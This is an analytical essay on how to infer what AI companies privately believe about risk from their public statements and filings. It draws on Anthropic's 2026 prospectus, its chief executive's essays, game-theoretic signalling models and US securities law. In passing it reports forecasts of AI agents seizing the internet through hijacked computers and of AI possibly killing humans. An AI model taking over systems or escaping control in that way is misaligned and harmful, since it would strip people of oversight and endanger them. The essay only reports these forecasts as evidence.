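# Inferring what AI developers privately believe from their public safety statements and regulatory filings

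## What is being inferred, and from which documents

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence write a good deal about the harm it might do, in blog posts, technical reports on their models, evidence to legislatures and, when they sell shares to the public, filings with securities regulators. Researchers, journalists and officials read these statements partly to infer how dangerous the companies' leaders and staff privately think their technology is. The inference is hard because people adjust what they say to suit their audience.

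Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, provided an example in the autumn of 2026. Its prospectus, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public, said that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* adds that the company tied this danger to developers building and running such systems without enough safeguards and oversight. Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow down, and that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) might be able to take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps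 hundreds of billions of dollars. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend, wrote on X that AI "could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

The three statements seem to express very different levels of alarm, partly because they are about different things. Hubinger added that he thinks the risk from present models is low, and that he worries about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes both remarks. Amodei's forecast concerned economic damage within a year. The quoted words of the prospectus include no date or probability. Tone can also mislead in the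 other direction. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) compared Amodei's essay with the posts of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic in protest, and found that they shared a diagnosis and disagreed only about the remedy. Anyone claiming a gap between two statements therefore first has to check that both concern the same danger, time span and conditions.

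A private view is what a person or a company's decision-makers believe about AI risk when not addressing outsiders. A public position is what a company or its officers tell outsiders, whether or not they believe it. When the two differ, one possible reason is audience-directed messaging, which means choosing content, emphasis or wording to suit the audience. Hubinger's post does not fit either term neatly, because he was addressing outsiders but not as an officer setting out the company's position. He also wrote "we", so it is unclear whose belief he was reporting.

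### Whose belief

An AI company contains founders, directors, lawyers and several thousand employees, and they disagree. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them and raced anyway. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Amodei wrote in a second essay, dated 30 November 2026, that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Hubinger and Amodei can both be sincere, so a reader who wants to know what "Anthropic believes" has to choose between their views or combine them.

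The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that the simplest definition of a group's belief, whatever most of its members believe, fails for groups that must act on reasons. Pettit's example in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* has three judges deciding whether to grant a retrial. The law requires one if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the police forced a confession. Judge A finds only inadmissible evidence and Judge B finds only a forced confession, so both favour a retrial. Judge C finds neither and opposes it. The judges therefore favour a retrial by two to one, but they also reject each ground for it by two to one, which leaves no reason to grant it. To stay consistent, the court must adopt some judgement that most of its members reject. As Moen describes it, List and Pettit conclude that a group may have to form a set of judgements that few or none of its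 members hold, so the judgements belong to the group itself.

The same arithmetic could arise in a boardroom. One of three executives might think misuse of AI could be catastrophic, another that loss of control could be, and the third that neither could. Two of the three then believe AI could cause a catastrophe. But if they drafted a document risk by risk and kept only the dangers that a majority accepted, it would mention neither. The document would misrepresent what most of them believed, even though nobody had lied.

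Some critics dispute that such cases show that groups have minds. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports a first empirical test of the argument, finds no break between the attitudes of groups and those of their members, and treats the puzzle as one about the design of institutions. Other critics add that members vote strategically, so the group's "judgement" may reflect who manoeuvred best. The warning applies to company documents on either view, because a text that a committee has agreed on can differ from what its members believe.

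Jennifer Lackey approaches group belief through lying. On one well-known account, called joint acceptance, a group believes whatever its members have agreed to let stand as the group's view. Suppose the directors of a tobacco company know that smoking is addictive and harmful, but agree for commercial reasons that the company's view will be that it is not. Lying is asserting what one believes to be false, so on this account the company believes its own advertising and has not lied. A review of Lackey's *The Epistemology of Groups* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* calls this objection compelling. On her own account, a group's belief depends on what the members who matter to its decisions believe, and on whether their reasons fit together. Two executives might agree that a model is safe, one because he trusts the safeguards and the other because she thinks the model is too weak to do harm.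 Lackey would hesitate to call that a belief of the company, and the executives may well disagree about the next, stronger model. *New Frontiers in Epistemic Evaluation*, a reply to Lackey, questions whether conflicting reasons always prevent a shared opinion from being assessed. Hyska's reply, *On group lies and lying to oneself* (2023), argues that Lackey's full theory leaves groups unusually prone to ignorance of their own beliefs, and that a group that does not know what it believes may escape the charge of lying.

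The joint-acceptance account is no use for inferring belief from statements, because it defines a company's belief as its official position, so the two can never differ. "The company believes" becomes testable when it refers to particular people with the power to decide. At Anthropic, it is fairly clear who formally holds that power. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes a single founders' share that carries 50.1% of the votes on normal matters, alongside a trust that elects a majority of the board. The private view that bears most on the company's conduct is therefore the founders', and a researcher's fears are evidence about it only so far as the founders share them.

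### Five explanations of a gap

A statement may still look too strong or too weak after a reader has matched the danger, the dates and the conditions. Critics most often suspect exaggeration to impress. Some people in Silicon Valley say that Amodei overstates the risks to boost Anthropic's reputation and business, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*; he replies that his concerns are genuine. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the regulation he wants would burden newcomers and protect established companies. If exaggeration is the cause, warnings should be strongest in front of people who might reward them, such as customers, recruits and legislators, and talk inside the company should be calmer. Warnings should also fade once they start to hurt the company. The benefit to Anthropic doesn't show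 whether Amodei is sincere, because an executive who really feared AI would ask for much the same rules as one who only wanted to protect the business.

Coxon made the opposite charge, that people at AI companies understate their fears to reassure others. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press to sound sensible but express fear in private. He is only one source, and he had just resigned and wanted to change the industry's course, though he had worked inside two of the companies concerned. thezvi suspects something similar in the prospectus, where he reads Anthropic as wanting to sound as much like a normal company as possible. Amodei told Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) that, as powerful systems came closer, he had wanted to say his views "more forcefully, more publicly". He could equally well have been holding back before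 or growing more convinced. If people at these companies are understating their fears, they should express more alarm in internal messages than in press interviews, and speak more frankly once they leave.

Out of legal caution, a lawyer may add remote dangers to a list of risks so that shareholders cannot later complain that they weren't warned, or delete a sentence that a plaintiff could quote as an admission. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. One sign of legal caution is that the same author describes the same subject differently depending on the document's legal status. A regulatory filing, for example, would probably use "could" and "may" instead of probabilities, and describe harm to the world as harm to the business. Boston 25 News quotes several passages of this kind,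 in which Anthropic warns that a safety failure "could adversely affect our business".

A belief can also be both sincere and self-serving. Amodei holds that careful work can make the risks of AI very small, and thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, observes that he has to believe this, because nothing else would justify the company's strategy of competing at the frontier to improve the industry's standards. Coxon described similar reasoning at Anthropic, where people think they must build the technology themselves because nobody else will act responsibly. In such a case the private view matches the public position, and the distortion is in how the person weighed the evidence, so leaked messages would repeat the argument of the published essays. A better test is whether the belief shifts when the company's interests do, or whether its holder can say what would change his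 mind. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that safe development was impossible, and the value of that promise depends on what evidence would persuade him.

The remaining possibility is that developers have no settled view. Amodei concedes, in a passage that Infobae quotes, that researchers still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside the models. People in that position may give a high estimate one day and a low one a few days later without meaning to mislead anyone. One would then expect them to contradict themselves in front of the same audience, change their estimates sharply after dramatic events, differ widely from their colleagues, and be as inconsistent in internal messages as in public ones. People also change their views for good reasons. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that slowing AI had made little sense in 2023 and that the events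 of the preceding few months had changed his mind, so a difference between his 2023 and 2026 statements need not involve concealment.

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same text. For example, founders who fear AI may sign a prospectus after their lawyers have added remote risks and their bankers have toned down the language.

### The documents

How much of an author's own view a document reflects depends on who drafts it, who will read it and who can edit it. The table shows the usual arrangement, but practice varies between companies.

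| Document | Usual author | Main readers | Who can change the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post or essay | Staff, or an executive writing under their own name | Public, press, policymakers, possible recruits | Communications staff and sometimes lawyers; fewer people for a personal essay |
| System card (a technical report on one model's abilities, tests and safeguards) | Research and safety teams | Specialists, customers, regulators | Research managers, policy and legal staff |
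| Safety framework (a policy on which AI capabilities trigger which safeguards) | Safety and policy teams | Regulators, other developers, critics | Executives, directors, lawyers |
| Prospectus (Form S-1) | Executives and lawyers | Prospective shareholders, securities regulator | Outside law firms, banks, auditors |
| Annual report (Form 10-K) | Finance and legal staff | Shareholders, securities regulator | Lawyers, auditors, directors |
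| Consultation response (a submission to a government that has asked for views) | Policy team | Officials drafting a rule | Executives, lawyers |
| Testimony to a legislature | An executive, with policy staff | Legislators, press | Advisers for the prepared text; nobody for live answers |
| Internal message | Any employee | Colleagues | Nobody, though the sender may foresee a leak or a lawsuit |

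More people handle the prospectus than any of the other documents. The State of AI notes that officers and directors sign it and four of the largest banks underwrite the Anthropic offering, whereas for five years the company had faced unusually little penalty for discussing existential risk. Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if it carries no direct penalty for the speaker, and a "costly signal" if it would carry a larger penalty for someone without the belief. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), a satirical piece, names the law firms involved as Wilson Sonsini for Anthropic, and Cooley and Wachtell for OpenAI. Securities law also affects blog posts. Anthropic's announcement that it had submitted a draft prospectus was two short paragraphs, written under a securities rule on such notices, and its wording reveals almost nothing about anyone's opinions.

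A document's type can change over time. Companies have written safety frameworks and system cards largely on their own terms, but Anthropic has proposed that US law require both from the largest developers, and a risk report at least every six months, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Once a regulator can punish an error in a system card, lawyers will probably edit it more closely, and a reader who compares cards from before and after such a law could mistake legal caution for a change of belief. Internal messages are the most attractive evidence of a private view because they have the fewest editors, but their writers still have to persuade colleagues and please managers.

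### Why the answer matters

Legislators know much less about unreleased models than the developers do, and they have begun to write rules partly on the developers' word. Amodei's November proposals include independent testing, government power to block unsafe models and a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. Such rules could shut out competitors for little gain in safety if executives exaggerate the danger, and may be far too weak if they understate it. Investors face a similar problem. Reuters reported that Anthropic could raise as much as $100 billion at a valuation of about $2 trillion, but the draft prospectus gave no figure for spending on safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Shareholders must judge from the wording how seriously management takes a risk that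 could destroy much more than their investment. The public also bears this risk but has no vote in the company. Four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if these slow development, Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. He expects the Congress elected in November 2026 to be more likely than the last to take major action, though the president can veto its bills.

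## When a statement reveals belief: the theory of signals

Legislators and shareholders who read a company's warning usually can't check whether its leaders believe it, but they can ask how likely the company would have been to issue the same warning if its leaders weren't worried. Economists have worked on this problem since the 1970s, and their answers depend largely on what the speaker gives up or risks by making the statement and on who hears it.

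### Costly signals

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) describes employers who cannot tell productive applicants from unproductive ones. In his simplest example, a productive worker is worth 2 to an employer and an unproductive one is worth 1. Both can buy education, which doesn't make them more productive. Each unit costs the productive worker 0.5 and the unproductive worker 1, because the unproductive worker finds studying harder. Employers pay 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everyone else, so qualifying raises a worker's pay by 1. If employers require 1.5 units, the productive worker spends 0.75 to qualify, but the unproductive worker would have to spend 1.5 and doesn't. Employers can then identify productive workers by their education. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units has this effect. Below 1 everyone qualifies and above 2 no one does, so employers can't tell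 the workers apart.

The same reasoning applies to an AI company that says it fears its own technology. The company is sincere if its leaders hold that fear and insincere if they don't. A signal separates the two types when the benefit of being believed, B, is greater than the signal's cost, C, for a sincere company but less than C for an insincere one.

A large cost is not enough to make an action reveal what a company's leaders believe. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reputation for caution is worth $100 million to any AI company and that an outside safety audit costs $40 million. Worried and unworried companies will both buy the audit, so the purchase reveals nothing about their leaders' beliefs. If the audit cost $120 million, neither would buy it, which would be equally uninformative. The audit can distinguish them only if it costs the unworried company more, for instance because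 that company has neglected its safeguards and must spend another $80 million to pass.

A signal that costs every company the same can still separate sincere companies from insincere ones if the sincere ones gain more from being trusted. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which asks how the United States could reassure rival states that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, argues that with such systems the insincere party may have more to gain. A restrained government and an aggressive one both want to avoid a preventive attack, but the aggressive one also gains the chance to dominate its rivals later. It will therefore make any fixed sacrifice that the restrained government would make, and then wait. The argument is weaker for companies, because they answer to courts and customers in a way that a dominant state would not. It still applies to a company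 that expects public trust to give it time to build something enormously valuable, because such a company would pay for audits and safety research whether or not it shared the fears that motivate them.

Patell and Guest also drop the usual assumption that the sender's character stays fixed. Governments change their personnel, and people who gain power may change their aims. The same is true of companies, so an expensive act is evidence mainly about the people who were in charge when the company decided on it.

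### Weighing a warning in odds

Few real signals completely separate sincere speakers from insincere ones. Most are only somewhat more common among the sincere. The likelihood ratio measures this difference by dividing the probability that a worried firm would make the statement by the probability that an unworried firm would. An observer multiplies their prior odds that the firm is worried by this ratio to get their updated odds.

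The numbers in this example are invented. An observer begins with a probability of 0.5 that a firm is worried about its technology, or odds of 1 to 1. Worried firms issue a public warning with probability 0.9. Unworried firms issue one with probability 0.7, since a warning may also impress customers or satisfy lawyers. A warning therefore multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, which raises the probability only to 0.56. Delaying a product is rarer and costs more. Worried firms do it with probability 0.4 and unworried firms with probability 0.05, so a delay multiplies the odds by 8 and raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.89.

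| What the firm does | Probability if worried | Probability if unworried | Likelihood ratio | Probability of worry afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issues a voluntary warning | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.29 | 0.56 |
| Issues no warning, though free to | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Delays a product | 0.4 | 0.05 | 8 | 0.89 |
| Does not delay | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Issues a warning that every firm must give | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

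A compulsory warning does not change the observer's estimate, however frightening its wording, and boilerplate in securities filings is close to compulsory. The table also shows that the observer learns more from the absence of a voluntary warning than from its presence, because most firms of either kind issue one. The absence lowers his estimate from 0.5 to 0.25.

Repeated warnings add less evidence than they seem to. Five independent warnings would have a combined likelihood ratio of about 3.5 and raise the probability that the firm is worried to 0.78, but five warnings that one press office copied from a single text count as one. The result also depends on the starting probability. A sceptic who gave the firm only a 0.1 chance of being worried would reach 0.47 after learning of the delay.

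The probabilities are hard to estimate in practice because nobody has a sample of AI companies whose private views are known. The result for the delay depends heavily on the assumption that unworried firms almost never delay. If they delay for ordinary commercial reasons with probability 0.3, the ratio falls to 1.33 and the delay is barely better evidence than the warning.

### Signals that are easy to fake

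Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, borrows two examples of a similar problem from biology. A Thomson's gazelle that sees a predator jumps high into the air, which a slow or weak gazelle can't easily do. Poisonous frogs advertise their poison with bright colours, but harmless frogs can copy the colours, and every imitator makes them a less reliable guide for predators. A signal that only the right kind of sender can produce is credible without any added sacrifice. Where imitation is possible, requiring a sacrifice can make the signal credible, provided that honest senders can still bear it.

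Published ethical principles are like the frog's colours, because any company can print them. Rosenstock adds that even if the employees who draft these principles describe their own intentions honestly, outsiders may still learn nothing reliable about how the company will behave. Proof that the drafters were sincere would not settle whose belief the document expresses. She concludes that observers cannot detect intentions and should look for evidence that a company would find hard to produce unless its claim were true. The result of an outside tester's attempt to break a model's safeguards is closer to that standard than a promise to take safety seriously.

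Rewarding a signal also makes it less informative. In a story that Rosenstock retells, colonial officials in India offered a bounty for dead cobras, which encouraged people to breed them. Similarly, if customers and legislators begin to reward companies for sounding worried, more unworried companies will issue warnings. In the invented example, if the probability that an unworried firm issues a warning rose from 0.7 to 0.85, the likelihood ratio would fall from 1.29 to 1.06, and a warning would be almost no evidence of worry. The same sentence about catastrophic risk may therefore deserve quite different weights in 2019 and 2026.

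### What cheap talk can convey

Most public statements about AI risk carry no direct penalty for the speaker. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that such statements can still carry information if the speaker and the listener want roughly similar things. In its model, a sender who knows some fact can send any message without penalty, and a receiver acts after hearing it.

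Suppose a company knows how dangerous its model is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. An official wants to set rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants, while the company wants them looser by 0.1. If the official took precise figures at face value, a company whose model had a danger of 0.7 would report 0.6. The official would learn to add 0.1, the company would understate by more, and soon the official could learn nothing from precise reports.

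A company that would misstate an exact number may still choose honestly between two vague words. Suppose it wants strictness set 0.1 below the danger, and says "serious" when the danger is above 0.7 and "moderate" when it is below. An official who hears "moderate" knows only that the danger is between 0 and 0.7, so she sets the strictness at the average, 0.35. If she hears "serious", she sets it at 0.85. A company exactly at 0.7 wants 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it has no preference between the words. Above 0.7 it does better with "serious" and below 0.7 with "moderate", so it uses both honestly. With a difference of 0.1, it wouldn't use a finer scale honestly. Once the difference reaches 0.25, even two words aren't credible, and the official ignores the company. She could also ignore it when the difference is small, because a company that expects to be ignored has no reason to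 choose its words carefully.

Vague language in a public position may therefore reflect conflicting interests as well as legal caution or unsettled views. Under the model, an observer also needs to know whether the company wants looser or stricter rules. If it wants looser rules, "serious" covers a narrow range of high dangers, while "moderate" covers everything else. If it wants stricter rules, its reassurances are more precise and its alarms cover a wide range. Critics who accuse Anthropic of wanting regulation to shut out competitors assume it wants stricter rules. A reader who thinks it fears regulation should give its alarms more weight.

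The model leaves out some constraints on real speakers. Executives speak to the same officials year after year and can lose a reputation for accuracy. Patell and Guest treat private diplomatic assurances as a standard case of cheap talk, but they think a long run of consistent statements gives some evidence of a government's aims.

### One statement, two audiences

Companies usually have more than one audience. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989), Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons compared what a speaker can credibly tell two listeners separately with what the speaker can credibly tell them together, and found that neither setting always makes the speaker more honest.

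Suppose a company knows whether its new model is dangerous or safe, and talks to investors and legislators. Either way, it wants investors to think the model is safe and legislators to think it is dangerous, perhaps because strict rules would hold back newcomers. The investors' belief is worth 3 to the company (these amounts are again invented). The legislators' belief is worth 5 if the model really is dangerous, because the company then badly needs rivals to slow down too, but only 1 if it is safe. In a private meeting with investors, the company will say the model is safe whether or not it is, so investors have no reason to believe it. Legislators can't trust its private warnings for the same reason.

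When the company speaks publicly, it must give legislators and investors the same message. If the model is dangerous, saying so gains the company 5 with legislators and loses it 3 with investors. If the model is safe, saying so gains it 3 with investors and loses it 1 with legislators. Telling the truth brings a net gain of 2 in either case, so both audiences can believe the public statement even though neither could believe a private one. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

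A small change in the company's incentives reverses the result. Suppose the company wants legislators to know the truth, because officials who understand a danger can help contain it, and their accurate belief is worth 2 to the company. It will now brief them honestly in private. In public, however, the company would gain 2 and lose 3 by admitting that a model is dangerous, so it calls every model safe, and readers can't use its public statements to tell which models are dangerous. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion.

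A difference between what a company tells officials in confidence and what it publishes doesn't by itself show which version is closer to its private view. To judge that, one has to work out what the company wanted from each audience. The comparison also assumes that both audiences hear the public statement. A company that writes one document for investors and another for legislators mostly avoids having to make a single statement that suits both, unless journalists or opponents compare the two.

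### What silence reveals

The results on cheap talk concern claims that nobody can check. Some facts about an AI company can be checked, such as a test result or the size of its safety budget, and the company mainly chooses whether to publish them. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, argued separately in 1981 that buyers should assume the worst about a seller who stays silent.

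Suppose five companies have models with safety scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where 5 is the safest. Each company knows its score and can prove it for free, but cannot fake a better one. If all five stay silent, the public assumes each model scores the average, which is 3. The companies with 4 and 5 then publish because their scores are higher than that. The public now expects an average of 2 from the remaining three, so the company with 3 publishes. That leaves an average of 1.5, so the company with 2 publishes. Only the company with the worst score stays silent, and the public can infer its score from its silence. Economists call this unraveling.

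This chain of disclosures stops early if proving a score harms the company. Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) analysed harms such as the help that published figures give to competitors. In the example, if publishing does harm equivalent to 0.6 points, the company with a score of 2 would end up with 1.4. It does better by staying silent, because the public assumes silent companies score 1.5. AI developers have some good reasons of this kind for silence. Brundage's *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* points out that the information needed to show that a system is harmless may compromise security, privacy or intellectual property. For example, a full account of how a model failed a test on biological weapons might help someone build one.

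Unraveling also stops if the public doesn't know whether a company has anything to publish, a case that Ronald Dye studied in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose that half of all companies have never run the test. Companies with scores of 1 and 2 can then stay silent and be mistaken for untested ones, and the public's best guess at a silent company's score is about 2.6. Requiring every company to run a test could therefore make silence more revealing, even if publishing the result remained voluntary.

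The argument also requires the audience to notice what is missing. Rosenstock observes that companies often advertise a product's good score on one measure and omit its poor score on a related one, and that people accept this as normal business. People usually assume that a speaker has told them what matters, so a selection of true statements can mislead them.

Hindustan Times observed that Anthropic's draft prospectus gave no figure for safety spending. The company must know roughly what it spends, but it may fear that rivals would use the number, or have no agreed way to decide which research counts as safety. The omission is therefore only a weak reason to suspect that the figure would not impress investors. Silence reveals even less about private views, because a company can prove how much it spent but not what its chief executive believes, so the unravelling argument doesn't apply to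 silence about belief.

### The delayed release of Claude

*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the best-known attempt to apply this theory to AI companies. It sorts costs into four kinds, using a scheme that Quek (2020) developed for international relations in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*. The scheme classifies costs by when the sender incurs them and whether its later conduct can change them. The examples in the table are from CSET.

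| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Effect of later conduct | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test AI models |
| Sunk cost | At once | None | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment cost | Later | None | Sustained verification of AI systems |
| Reducible cost | At once | Recovers some of it over time | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

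CSET defines a costly signal as one for which the sender incurs a cost if it fails to carry out a promise or threat. Strictly, this definition excludes sunk and installment costs, which the sender incurs even if it keeps its word. These costs can reveal belief only through the sender's willingness to bear them, so inferences from them depend most on the assumption that an insincere company would refuse. Quek also ran experiments on how much each kind of cost persuades people. All four kinds made a signal more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low. The experiments tested what convinces an audience, and an insincere sender can also be convincing.

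In its case study of companies, *Decoding Intentions* compares OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 with Anthropic's decision to delay its chatbot, Claude. Researchers valued the system card, published with the model in March 2023, as an account of the model's risks. The report judges that it worked less well as a signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had already driven competitors to hurry, and Google had created a faster route through its internal reviews. Anthropic had held Claude back until another company released a similarly capable chatbot. The report interprets this as willingness to give up revenue to avoid frantic corner-cutting, and classes the lost revenue as an installment cost.

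Helen Toner, who wrote *Decoding Intentions* with two others, sat on OpenAI's board. According to the New York Times, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reprimanded her for the paper and told colleagues by email that it was dangerous to the company at a time when the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. This is a judgement about likelihood ratios, since directors rarely criticise their own company and outsiders take notice when one does. Toner defended the paper as academic work. Her board seat gives readers a reason to check the paper's comparison between the two companies, though a bias in OpenAI's favour would have led her to the opposite verdict.

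Anthropic has given several reasons for delaying the release of the first Claude. *Core Views on AI Safety* says that the company trained the model in spring 2022, prioritized safety research over public release, and began to release the model once the gap between it and the best public systems had narrowed. Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company waited roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was and whether it wanted to start a race. In February 2026 he emphasized the race, saying in an interview reported by NDTV that the decision was "very commercially expensive" and had probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. These accounts are compatible but imply different private views. A company that worried only about embarrassing or abusive answers, and not about catastrophe, would also postpone a product whose safety it doubted.

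How much the delay reveals about the founders' beliefs depends on the cost they expected in 2022, but Amodei made his estimate after ChatGPT's success was known. *Decoding Intentions* notes that even OpenAI had intended ChatGPT as a fairly inconspicuous research preview. Amodei has also told Fortune that when they started Anthropic "we didn't have any idea about how we would make money". A young company with no settled business may have thought that it was giving up very little by waiting. An unworried company in that position might also have waited, to improve the product or prepare to serve customers, and the likelihood ratio of a delay would then fall from 8 towards 1.

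Anthropic may also have delayed for the sake of its reputation. It hires from a community that cares about AI risk and asks governments to trust its advice, and the story of the delay helps with both. If the founders foresaw this, they could expect to recover some of the cost, and an insincere company would have had more reason to do the same. But hardly anyone outside the company knew of the delay in 2022, which weakens this explanation. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that not all signals are intentional. An unadvertised delay may be better evidence of belief than one that a company stages for the public, even though it barely counts as a signal in the economists' sense.

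Anthropic's later releases do little to show whether it delayed Claude out of fear of a race or for commercial reasons. If it had a lasting fear of racing, it might have kept holding back models that were ahead of the field. A commenter on *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, asked the company whether it had a policy of not releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. By the commenter's account, Anthropic said no and added that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably ahead when it came out. This account is second-hand, and Anthropic could have changed its policy even if its original worry was real. Amodei said in the podcast interview reported by NDTV that Anthropic felt able to release Claude once another company had set off the race. But a company that had delayed for commercial reasons would also have stopped delaying once it had a business to run.

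On balance, the delay is moderate evidence that Anthropic's founders were worried in 2022, and weaker evidence about which danger worried them. It deserves more weight than a published warning because it carried at least some commercial risk and began before the company could expect praise for it. *Decoding Intentions* ascribes a motive more confidently than the delay justifies. A revenue forecast or board paper from mid-2022 would help more than any later interview, since it would show what the founders thought they were giving up.

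## Large studies of securities filings

Companies listed in the United States must publish an account of their risks every year, while their board papers may never become public. Researchers have begun to analyse thousands of these accounts to learn what companies write about AI and when they started. Lawyers draft the risk factors with future lawsuits in mind, so how much the wording reveals about anyone's private view depends on securities law.

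### The law behind a risk factor

Item 105 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s Regulation S-K requires a company to discuss the material factors that make its shares speculative or risky. The rule discourages companies from listing risks that "could apply generically to any registrant" (reproduced in FindLaw, 2025). A factor is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on how likely it is and how large it would be.

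Executives with very different beliefs about the chance of an AI catastrophe can therefore approve the same warning that one "could" happen. Suppose a company is worth $500 billion and a catastrophe would wipe out its value. The expected loss is $500 million if the chance is 0.1%, and $100 billion if it is 20%. Courts don't apply the test as a formula, but a cautious lawyer might include the risk in either case, and Item 105 doesn't require a probability.

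Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought the shares sue for damages if the registration documents, including the prospectus, misstated a material fact or left out one that was legally required or needed to keep other statements from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors, the officers who signed and the banks that underwrote the offering can be liable too, unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care.

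In practice, this penalises companies more for omitting a danger than for exaggerating one. If a company omits a danger that later materialises, the share price falls, and buyers who lost money can argue that the filing misled them. If it lists dangers that never materialise, buyers lose nothing from the warnings. Investors who were frightened away didn't buy, so they have no claim under Section 11. Lawyers therefore have good reason to add remote dangers and little reason to delete them, whatever the executives think of those dangers.

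Exaggeration carries some legal risk when it flatters the company. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the SEC has penalised firms for "AI-washing", or making misleading claims about their AI. A warning that a product is powerful enough to be dangerous could become such a claim if it overstates what the product can do.

The pressure to include everything is weaker in annual reports. Investors who sue over them usually rely on the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which requires them to show intent or recklessness. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't use the rule's ban on misleading statements to sue over a pure omission, even of something that Regulation S-K requires. They can still sue if an omission makes a statement misleading, and the SEC can still enforce the disclosure requirement.

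Companies still list many risks. SEC chairman Paul Atkins recalled in a speech that when the agency extended risk factors to annual reports in 2005, commissioners expected two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night" (Thomson Reuters, *SEC Chairman Atkins Offers Details on Planned Disclosure Rule Reforms*). The section has since become one of the longest in the report. Companies listed almost 32 risk factors on average, according to *SEC Risk Factors Disclosure Analysis* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). In 2020 the SEC changed the standard from the "most significant" factors to the "material" ones. It also required companies to move generic risks to the end under a separate heading, according to JD Supra.

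According to Bloomberg Law's *SEC’s Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures* (2026), Atkins thinks companies feel compelled to "catalog nearly every conceivable contingency to guard against hindsight litigation". He wants to cut disclosure rules, which gives him a reason to describe risk lists as padded, but his explanation fits the incentives under Section 11. Mayer Brown's *Chair Atkins Addresses Materiality And Shareholder Proposal Reform* reports that he has also urged companies not to include a disclosure just because their peers do. If companies followed that advice, listing a risk would be better evidence that someone at the company took it seriously.

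Courts treat statements of opinion differently from warnings. Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing-home residents, told investors in a share offering that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug makers, and investors sued under Section 11. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement merely because it proves wrong. "We believe" is false if the speaker doesn't hold the belief. It can also mislead if the speaker conceals facts showing that the opinion lacks the basis an investor would expect, such as never having consulted a lawyer.

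A company that writes "we believe our safeguards are adequate" is making a claim about its own state of mind that a court can test. If its safety staff had told executives the opposite, the company could face costly liability for the statement. A warning that safeguards "may" fail avoids that risk, so lawyers have reason to prefer it.

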